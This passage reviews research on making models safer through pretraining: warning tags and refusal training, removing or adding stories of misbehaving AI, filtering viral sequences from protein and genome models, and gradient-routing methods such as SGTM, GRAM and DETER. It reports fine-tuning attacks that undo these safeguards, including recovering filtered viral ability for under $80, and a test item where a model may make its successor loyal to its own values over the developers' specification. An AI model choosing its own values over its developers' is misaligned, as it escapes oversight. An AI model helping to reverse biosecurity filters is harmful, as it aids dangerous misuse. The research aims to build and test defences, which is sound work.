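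A warning tag was also inserted at random points in unsafe text, filling about 5% of the positions. When the model writes, a search procedure generates several continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the model with safety pretraining. Refusal training then reduced the rates for all of the models to what the team calls near-zero. The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, and again measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with.

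| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with essays on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues conclude from the second row that a model trained without harmful text can't learn to respond to it properly. This may be right, but a rise of five points is modest evidence. The filter also removed every page with a score above 0, including mild ones, so the training data lost a lot of ordinary discussion of difficult subjects along with the abuse. A filter that removed only the worst pages might have done better.

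The gains further down the table may also have a simpler explanation. A model that practises refusing throughout pretraining gets much more practice than one that starts at the end, whether or not it has a better concept of harm. The final figure of 8.4% depends on the search procedure, which a user of an open-weight model can switch off, so 20.0% is probably the more relevant figure for such a model. Tags are of little use if added late, since the rate was about 30% when the team added them only during fine-tuning.

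Fine-tuning on mathematics problems is also a milder test than fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on harmful examples, both a standard model and the one from *Safety Pretraining* complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. The paper's own method, which adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text, kept the rate low. But the researchers made the attack easier to resist. They mixed about 30 examples from each model's original instruction training into the attacker's data, and they added a marker to each prompt that made their own model begin with a reflection. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could do both, but someone who had downloaded the weights would have no reason to do either.

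*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a much narrower form of rewriting, which changes only the toxic passages in a document and tries to preserve the meaning of the rest. This lowered the probability of toxic output from GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, from 0.42 to 0.18.

### When to introduce the harmful material

A model might benefit from seeing explanations of harmful subjects later in pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on safe text alone until they added the rewritten pages, refusals and essays. They did this from the start, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never.

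With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before fine-tuning, and the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at about 20% worked best. With the warning tags and search procedure, starting immediately was generally better, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant.

A later start also means less safety material in total, so timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. Their comparison shows that training on safe text alone is worse than training on safe text with rewritten pages. It does not show that filtering is worse than not filtering, because it includes no model trained on raw web text. The safe-only model also recalled fewer facts, scoring 6.0% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge,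 compared with 12.7% for the model trained with rewritten pages from the start.

These experiments complicate the explanation that Li and colleagues proposed. Probes separated safe from unsafe text best in the models trained on the safety material from the start, but those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling. A clear internal distinction seems to help mainly when a method uses it, such as steering or a search that avoids the tag.

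### Removing stories about misbehaving AI

Language models also train on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction in which it turns on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. They started from the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model of *Deep Ignorance* and trained a second model with most text about AI removed (about 9% of documents in the main training stage). For two more models, they kept that text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

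In each test question, the model chooses between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The figures show how often the models made the bad choice before further training. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

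| Training data | Questions covered by the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed a propensity by a useful amount here, but adding good examples worked far better, and combining the two worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The model also improved on the second set of questions, which suggests that it had not merely memorized answers. However, it only had to choose the better of two written options, which falls far short of showing that it would behave well in a real task.

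The differences partly survived fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Even the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as in the 4chan experiments, early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target.

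### Harms of knowledge and harms of behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. To test this, they attacked two of the instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, repeated five times, broke the filtered model almost as easily as the unfiltered one. When the prompt included examples of harmful answers, the filtered model was substantially more likely to comply. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well. The researchers warn that results from models this small may not hold for larger ones.

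Filtering roughly halved toxic output in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, and it reduced bad choices in those by Tice and colleagues. The failures came when someone gave the model harmful examples or trained it further. Filtering seems to change the model's default behaviour, but not in a way that lasts.

Differences between the tests may also explain part of the contrast with the more durable biology filter. A biology exam gives marks only for correct answers. The judge in the compliance test considered both whether the model tried to help and whether it succeeded, so a willing but ignorant model could still get partial credit for complying. Nobody has given both kinds of test to the same filtered models. The biology models might be as willing as unfiltered ones to help with a weapon, but less able to do so.

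Glarou and Jaggi's medical models give some support to the distinction between facts and habits, since they recovered the style of medical articles much sooner than the knowledge needed for exams. Tone is presumably similar to style, and a few thousand examples can teach a model to be abusive. But image models also quickly learned a Pokémon character, which is specific knowledge. The amount an attacker has to teach may therefore predict the durability of filtering better than whether the model lacks a fact or a habit.

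Abusive text and dangerous information need different remedies. Rewriting a harmful page is meant to preserve its information, which makes sense for a page about lynching. A paper on making a virus more transmissible would be just as dangerous after a rewrite that added warnings and kept the method. A developer could delete such papers and rewrite or label abusive pages, but would first have to decide which harm each document could cause, and a manual for computer fraud might belong in both groups.

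## Protein and genome models trained without viral sequences

Protein and genome models are a cleaner test of filtering than chatbots because identifying a viral protein usually takes only a database lookup, while deciding whether a web page is harmful takes judgement. The developers of two open-weight models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left viral sequences out of the training data. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues compared 23 protein models trained with and without viral sequences. Filtering made the larger models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins, but less than $80 of computing reversed the loss.

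### What the models learn from sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, each standing for one of the 20 standard amino acids. ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, learned by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings. Genome models work with the four letters of DNA, and one of them, Evo 2, predicts the next letter in a sequence as a chatbot predicts the next token.

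These models learn which sequences evolution tends to keep, so they can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein. Researchers hide the position where the mutation occurs and calculate

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid).

If the model gives the original a probability of 0.40 and the replacement 0.02, the score is log 0.05, or about −3.0, which suggests that the mutation is harmful to the protein. Researchers check the scores by calculating their rank correlation with laboratory measurements of many mutations. The correlation is 1 if the scores and measurements put the mutations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

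Such predictions help vaccine designers, but they might also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually release biological models with open weights, so they can't rely on classifiers or account bans. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) calls filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice" for such models.

A developer can define the forget domain as every sequence that a public database lists under viruses. This definition is crude because it treats viruses that infect only bacteria the same as viruses that infect people. Some proteins from ordinary cells also closely resemble viral ones, so the developer has to decide whether to remove those too.

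### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 lost

ESM3-open has 1.4 billion parameters and predicts protein structure and function as well as sequence. The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how its training data was filtered. The developers compiled a set of about four million viral proteins, added proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely matched any protein in the set. They also deleted 14% of the keywords that users could put in a prompt, to stop the model from following requests about viruses and toxins.

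The team trained a second model with the same compute but no filtering, so the effect of filtering is fairly easy to isolate. Structure scores in the table run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the real structure.

| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure, viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

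A score of 0.17 is about what a simple table of common amino acid substitutions achieves. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the model has "essentially no information" about how the viral families they tested evolve. Yet filtering made its structure predictions for viral proteins only slightly worse, presumably because the same physics shapes all proteins. Even the unfiltered model did worse on viral mutations than EVMutation, an older statistical method that compares related sequences. On this test, then, the filter removed an ability that a better tool already provided.

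Evo 2 is much larger, with versions of 7 and 40 billion parameters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained the larger version on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded genomes badly. Its scores did not correlate with 18 sets of laboratory measurements on proteins from human viruses, and when the team prompted it for such proteins, the output was effectively random.

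A successful filter would produce these results, but there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare them with. Viral proteins are difficult even for models that have trained on them. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) finds that they are separated from cellular proteins in the internal representations of ESM3-open and of related models that did train on some viral data. Evo 2 might therefore have had some of its weakness even without the filter.

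Filtering may also have left more knowledge of viruses in Evo 2 than its developers' tests found. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the model independently in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes knowledge that testers can draw out of such models without retraining them.

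### A partial recovery with no baseline

Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo their safeguard. Black and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on genomes of viruses that infect humans. They withheld their code and some details of the method because of the risk of misuse.

In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, the recovery was partial at best. Perplexity on held-out viral genomes fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Guessing at random among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4, so even the fine-tuned model was not much better than chance. A control model fine-tuned on bacteriophages reached 3.73. With only 12 genomes in the test, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

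A second test measured how well the models predict which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. The score is the probability that a model ranks a mutation that helps the virus escape above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The original Evo 2 and the control did no better than chance, the retrained model scored 0.59, and EVEscape, a specialized tool, scored 0.8. EVEscape is therefore the better choice for these predictions, although a general model might eventually be useful for more tasks.

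This experiment can't show what share of the lost ability came back, because there is no score for an unfiltered Evo 2. Such a model might have scored 0.60 on the second test, making the recovery nearly complete, or 0.75, making it small. Maiwald and colleagues had this comparison because they pretrained the unfiltered models themselves. The Evo 2 team had also shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once to reduce computation, which may have damaged the model and made the recovery look smaller than it could be.

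### Five sizes and four filters

The models use the ESM-2 design and have 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. Each trained on about 315 billion tokens from a public protein database. Each broader filter also removes everything the narrower ones remove.

| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
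| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team trained 3-billion-parameter models only on the unfiltered data and on the data left by the two widest filters. It used official lists of dangerous pathogens only to sort the test proteins into groups, not to filter the training data.

The first of three tests measured the model's loss when predicting hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 other proteins. The second compared the model's mutation scores with 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins and 186 on others. The third checked whether a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The table shows how removing all viruses from the training data, but not their relatives, changed the results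 for viral proteins in the first two tests.

| Parameters | Change in viral loss | Change in viral mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it did in language models. Filtered models still improved on viruses as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Their mutation correlation rose by 0.071 from the smallest size to the largest, compared with 0.196 without filtering. On other proteins the gains were almost identical (0.231 and 0.232), and filtering never changed the loss by more than 0.008.

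The third test gave a similar result. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it by 0.6 points on other proteins. The small gain may have come from using the freed capacity for other proteins, or it could be variation between two training runs.

The widest filter is a useful test of overblocking because it removed about 1.9 million non-viral relatives, more than four for every viral protein. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered model's. This is encouraging, but the average could hide a larger increase in loss on the relatives, which made up about 4% of the dataset. If they also make up 4% of the test proteins, an increase of 0.15 on them, which a biologist who studies them might notice, would raise the average by only 0.006.

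Also removing proteins that resemble viral ones made almost no difference in the smallest models, but it raised viral loss by a further 0.086 in the largest. Larger models apparently learn more about viruses from these proteins. This supports the worry that a very capable model could work out some of what a narrow filter removes.

### One family carries most of the effect

An average over all viruses misrepresents the filter's effect. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounts for about 77.5% of the rise in viral loss at 3 billion parameters. The next-highest family accounts for less than 7%.

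The mutation tests are uneven too.

| Virus family | Sets of measurements | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae (includes dengue and Zika) | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (includes influenza) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (bacteriophages) | 5 | −0.010 |

Only the drop for Retroviridae is clearly distinguishable from no change. The six Retroviridae sets account for just over half of the total drop across all 31 sets, and excluding them reduces the average drop from 0.124 to about 0.07.

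A filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other family, so filtering had less room to reduce performance on influenza. The experiment's design may have contributed to the weaker influenza performance. To keep the tests fair, Maiwald and colleagues removed close matches to the test proteins, and to 917 other influenza proteins, from every training set, including the unfiltered one. A model trained on all available influenza sequences might perform better on influenza, and filtering could then cause a larger drop.

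For safety, the filter's effect on each kind of virus matters more than its average effect. The effect was largest for human viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. At 650 million parameters, loss on test proteins from these viruses, which are mostly retroviruses, rose by 0.361. It rose by 0.070 for listed viruses other than influenza A and by 0.008 for influenza A.

### Reversing the filter for less than $80

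Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. On average, the models matched the unfiltered model at every size, both in predicting hidden amino acids and in scoring mutations. On a few sets of mutation measurements, their performance remained lower by up to 0.136.

The most expensive capability to recover was predicting hidden amino acids at 3 billion parameters, which took $47 to $79 of computing. Even that was only about 0.4% of the computing needed for pretraining. Recovering mutation scores at the same size took roughly $16 to $23 at the same prices.

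The cost of recovery rose with model size, from about $1 at 150 million parameters to about $15 at 650 million. The team suggests that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But most of the increase between the two largest sizes may come from the extra computing a larger model needs for each token. The 3-billion-parameter model needs about four times as much computing per token as the 650-million one, and its recovery cost three to six times as much. If the cost only grows in proportion to size, restoring a model 30 times larger would take about $2,400, which is very little compared with the cost of training it.

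At 650 million parameters, recovery raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, a larger change than the filter had caused. This increase would hardly deter anyone, since someone who wanted both abilities could keep a copy of the original model for non-viral work.

These filters look less durable than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the attacks are not equivalent. The protein experiment gave the model back all the viral sequences that the filter had removed, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used a limited collection of papers. Viral sequences are also mostly public and already labelled, so collecting them takes far less expertise than collecting dangerous biology papers.

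Each model was also trained only once, so the reported significance tests cover differences between proteins, not between runs. The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the trend is steady across five model sizes, but small changes are less certain. The models were trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a fully trained model would probably show a larger gap.

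ESM-2 is also weaker on viruses than some other protein models. The results may not carry over to models that look up related sequences when making predictions, because those sequences might supply the missing information, as prompts did for filtered language models.

Like the exams for language models, these tests don't measure harm. Black and colleagues add that failure matters less in misuse than in legitimate work, because an ineffective weapon does less damage to its maker's aims than an ineffective vaccine does to public health. An average score could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

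### Controlling the data as well as the model

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or the data. Restricting the models means giving up open weights, a serious loss in a field that depends on them. Restricting the data would leave the weights open but make the missing knowledge harder to restore.

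Their results give some support to restricting data. When a filter removed only certain virus families, the 650-million-parameter model lost performance mostly on those families, and it could not make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. So if only a trusted group has the data on a family, a public model will probably stay bad at modeling that family.

The protection would be incomplete, because the filtered 3-billion-parameter model regained some of its viral ability when it was trained on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no viral filter or data restriction would cover. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's level before any such training. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed only 33% of the gap. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained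 behind.

A larger problem is that most of the relevant sequences are already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for governing certain pathogen data the way institutions govern sensitive health records. It also notes that nobody can take back high-risk data once it is on the open web. Restrictions would therefore be most useful for data that scientists have not yet published or collected, such as new measurements of how mutations change a virus. They would do little to stop someone from restoring what ESM3-open or Evo 2 lacks today.

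### What virologists lose

Scientists use these models for the same viral tasks that filtering is meant to weaken. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* uses ESM-2 to study mutations in the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus and concludes that such models can help people understand new viruses. ESM-2's training data included a version of that protein. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes another project that adapted ESM-2 with data on past variants and antibodies to predict how new variants would behave. A filtered model would have been a worse starting point for both. Black and colleagues mention that filtering would also likely hinder vaccine design, especially early in an epidemic, when time is short.

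The filter does less harm to legitimate research because it is easy to reverse. A virologist with a modest budget and some technical help can retrain a protein model on viral sequences, but so can an attacker. The filter is therefore mainly an inconvenience, and whether it does more good than harm depends on whether it stops more attackers than researchers, which nobody has measured. A large laboratory could probably retrain a model, but a small public health team without a machine-learning specialist might not be able to.

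Developers can also preserve more useful capabilities by filtering less. Evo 2's training data kept bacteriophages, which researchers study as a way to kill harmful bacteria, while the list of viruses filtered out for ESM3-open did not exempt them. In the experiments at 650 million parameters, removing only the families that infect humans raised viral loss by 0.102, compared with 0.161 for the widest filter, which removed 42 times as many proteins. The narrow filter had nearly two thirds of the effect and left most viral proteins in the training data. But it removed the viruses that doctors and vaccine designers most need to understand.

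## Training methods that isolate or suppress knowledge instead of only deleting data

Filtering gives every user the same weakened model, including the virologists who most need the removed knowledge. It also lets the model learn freely from any harmful text the classifier misses. Some newer methods keep the harmful text and restrict what the model learns from it. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) and gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) collect the unwanted knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can delete. DETER filters the text out of ordinary training, then uses some of it to train the model to predict such text badly. In small models, all three removed knowledge about as well as filtering, or better, but fine-tuning could still restore it.

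### Reserving part of a network for one subject

Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. Normally, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing limits which weights each example can change, so that knowledge of one subject builds up in a known part of the model.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called SGTM. A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing attention heads and a layer of hidden units. In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every block for biology. They then treated the training text differently depending on its label.

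| Training text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Everything else | All | All |

For biology text, the training program calculates every gradient and then sets those outside the reserved part to zero. Training on the text in the second row makes the rest of the network learn to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned from the biology text.

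### Why missed text ends up in the same place

Harmful text that the classifier misses falls into the last row, where it can change any weight, but training on it seems to update mostly the reserved part. Suppose the reserved units have already learned to predict Spanish from labelled stories. An unlabelled Spanish story will also activate those units, which already predict much of it, so the other weights have less error to correct. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes this process in a related method. Once the dedicated neurons fit a fact, there is little pressure on the shared neurons to learn it.

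Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in one of their small models trained on English and Spanish stories. With all restrictions off, they measured how strongly each kind of story would change each part of the network, relative to the size of its weights. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved weights. But the rest of the network received only slightly weaker updates from Spanish than from English, so update size can't fully explain the effect. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

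They also measured how much knowledge escaped into the rest of the network:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / Spanish tokens that the labels missed.

When the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that is a very small range, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than virology is from immunology.

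Rathi and Radford liken gradient routing to safeguards added after training, because it shapes the model's abilities through the model's own internal representations instead of external classifiers. SGTM still needs labels for some of the text, but those representations help sort the rest, so the developer can't know exactly what the reserved part of the model contains without testing it.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

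For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. About 3.7% of the text came from articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. A weak filter removed only those articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a lot of biology.

The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty, the percentage by which one could cut an unfiltered model's training compute and still reach the same loss.

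| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% to 6% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they were trained with the same total compute on less varied text, so SGTM's penalty compared with the weak filter is about 14%.

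Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter because its biology loss was higher at any given loss on other subjects. But a developer with a fixed budget gets the model at the end of training, when moving from the weak filter to SGTM removes a little more biology knowledge and a lot more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. This is worthwhile only if the last few percent of biology knowledge is especially dangerous.

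The recovery test used fine-tuning on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each model matched the unfiltered one on biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM withstood seven times as much fine-tuning as RMU, but only 8% more than the model trained on weakly filtered data. Even that lead may exist only because the SGTM model was weaker overall. When the researchers stopped training the weakly filtered model early to match SGTM's general knowledge, the two took about equally long to recover the removed knowledge. SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only superficially removed. The case for SGTM over filtering therefore depends on how it handles missed labels rather than on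 greater resistance to fine-tuning.

### One training run with several removable modules

SGTM has one reserved part. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, extended the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every block of the network. If h is the input to a layer, its output is

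core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + m₃ × nuclear physics(h) + m₄ × code(h),

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from the result. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen at this point. In the main experiment, they were actually frozen for only about half of such batches.

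When the general weights learn from a subject more often, the model performs better on it, but the knowledge is harder to remove. In a test on children's stories, letting these weights always learn instead of never raised performance from 0.88 to 1.04 on the topics to be kept and from 0.69 to 0.89 on the topics to be removed. During general training, GRAM also occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without one.

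These scores are compute ratios:

compute ratio = training an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss / the unfiltered model's full training.

A ratio of 1 means the model matches the fully trained unfiltered model, and 0.5 means it matches that model halfway through training. SGTM's 6% penalty corresponds to a ratio of 0.94. The table shows the average ratios in the children's stories experiment, which used models with 26 million parameters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

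| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering. In one prompt, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house before dawn. With the module for alien stories on, the model continues with the boy finding a small, glowing alien in his yard. With it off, he sees tiny robots working in the fields. The ratio for removed topics is still high because alien stories consist mostly of ordinary words, which the model can learn from other stories.

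### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

For a more realistic test, the team trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each specialist subject. The fourth subject, the programming language Lisp, represented specialized or private code. GRAM's average results over five versions of the model roughly matched those of filtering for general text, retained subjects and removed subjects.

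The five versions are the core alone and the core with any one of the four modules. Filtering requires a separate training run for each version, so GRAM uses a fifth of the compute. GRAM saves more compute as the number of versions grows, up to the 16 combinations that four modules allow, but it saves none if a developer wants only one version.

The team also achieved the same saving by training a model on filtered data, freezing it, and then training a small add-on set of weights for each subject. This method did about as well as GRAM and is much easier to fit into existing training. GRAM had an advantage when several subjects were on at once. Virology performance stayed steady with all four GRAM modules active but fell when the team combined the add-ons.

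GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. With half of the labels hidden, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The hidden labels were random, but a real classifier might miss one family of viruses almost completely, which would leave the virology module with fewer labelled examples to help it absorb the unlabelled ones.

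GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, including the widening gap on removed subjects. That gap is measured as a compute ratio. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones, according to the team's post *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on, which the team attributes to a change in how gradients were combined at that size.

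Another limit is that GRAM isolated research papers more clearly than it isolated subjects. The team removed Lisp from the general code but does not describe removing virology from the general web pages. A model without the virology module may therefore have learned a fair amount about viruses from those pages, and the filtered models it matched may have too.

The recovery test was small. The team fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, and repeated them up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues had used about 600 times as many tokens against their biology filter. The amount was also the same for every model size, so it equalled about 22% of the original text on a subject for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. Larger models might therefore have seemed harder to restore only because the attack was proportionally smaller. The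 team accepts that an attacker with much more data should expect partial recovery, even from a filtered model.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but only after pretraining. It adds removable weights to a frozen model to capture unwanted behaviour during later training. This avoids repeating pretraining, but it can't remove knowledge the frozen model already has.

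### Modules for single articles

A separate module for each subject is impractical if a developer might want to remove any one of millions of documents. Ghosal and colleagues instead assign each document a random selection from a shared pool of neurons. Their one-billion-parameter model had 8,000 of these neurons in each layer and used 100 of them for each article, which allows far more combinations than Wikipedia's six million articles need.

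Switching off an article's neurons removed facts found only in that article and preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere, much as retraining without the article would. This suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but it is less suitable for dangerous knowledge, because a method described in several papers would survive the removal of any one of them. The developer would first have to group all the papers on the subject, which requires the same labels that a filter needs.

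### Training against the removed text

DETER, by Glarou and Jaggi, has no removable part. The developer first filters medical documents out of the training data and trains on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step on some of the removed documents, in the opposite direction. In simplified form, if g is the gradient and η the learning rate, the steps are

ordinary step: new weight = weight − η × g

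suppression step: new weight = weight + c × η × g.

The first step lowers the loss on general text, and the second raises it on medical text. The second step is called gradient ascent, and c sets its strength. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model, but here ordinary training between suppression steps can repair harm to other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute, and the method needs up to about 50% more memory.

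The filter removes documents making up 20% of the text, while suppression uses only the most clearly medical 5%. Glarou and Jaggi chose this narrower set because a biology page used for suppression by mistake teaches the model to be bad at biology, whereas one filtered out by mistake is only absent from training.

Ordinary training and suppression must also keep separate records of past gradients, which the training program uses to adjust each step. Sharing these records made the model's knowledge of medicine look far more suppressed, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing them also did much more damage to its knowledge of biology.

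The table gives the results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The exam figures are losses on the correct answers, and all losses are shown as differences from the unfiltered model's loss. The last column shows how much fine-tuning on medical articles each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles.

| Method | General text | General exams | Biology exams | Medical exams | Tokens to recover |
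|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER withstood about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. Beyond the effect of the filter, it raised loss on biology exams by 0.15, which means the model typically gave each token of a correct answer about 14% less probability. It raised loss by 0.13 on general exams but only 0.03 on general text, so a developer who checked only general text would miss most of the damage.

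The loss in biology was greater in the smallest model, at 1.01 compared with 0.49 for filtering alone. This suggests that larger models can separate medicine from biology more cleanly, though the team also used weaker suppression on the largest model.

Suppression seems to make knowledge much harder to recover when it is applied during pretraining rather than afterward. In models of 521 million parameters, gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining increased the fine-tuning needed for recovery by only 6% over filtering, while gradient ascent during pretraining increased it 13.5-fold. Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining increased it to 16 times the amount needed after filtering, but raised the biology exam loss from 0.70 to 1.02.

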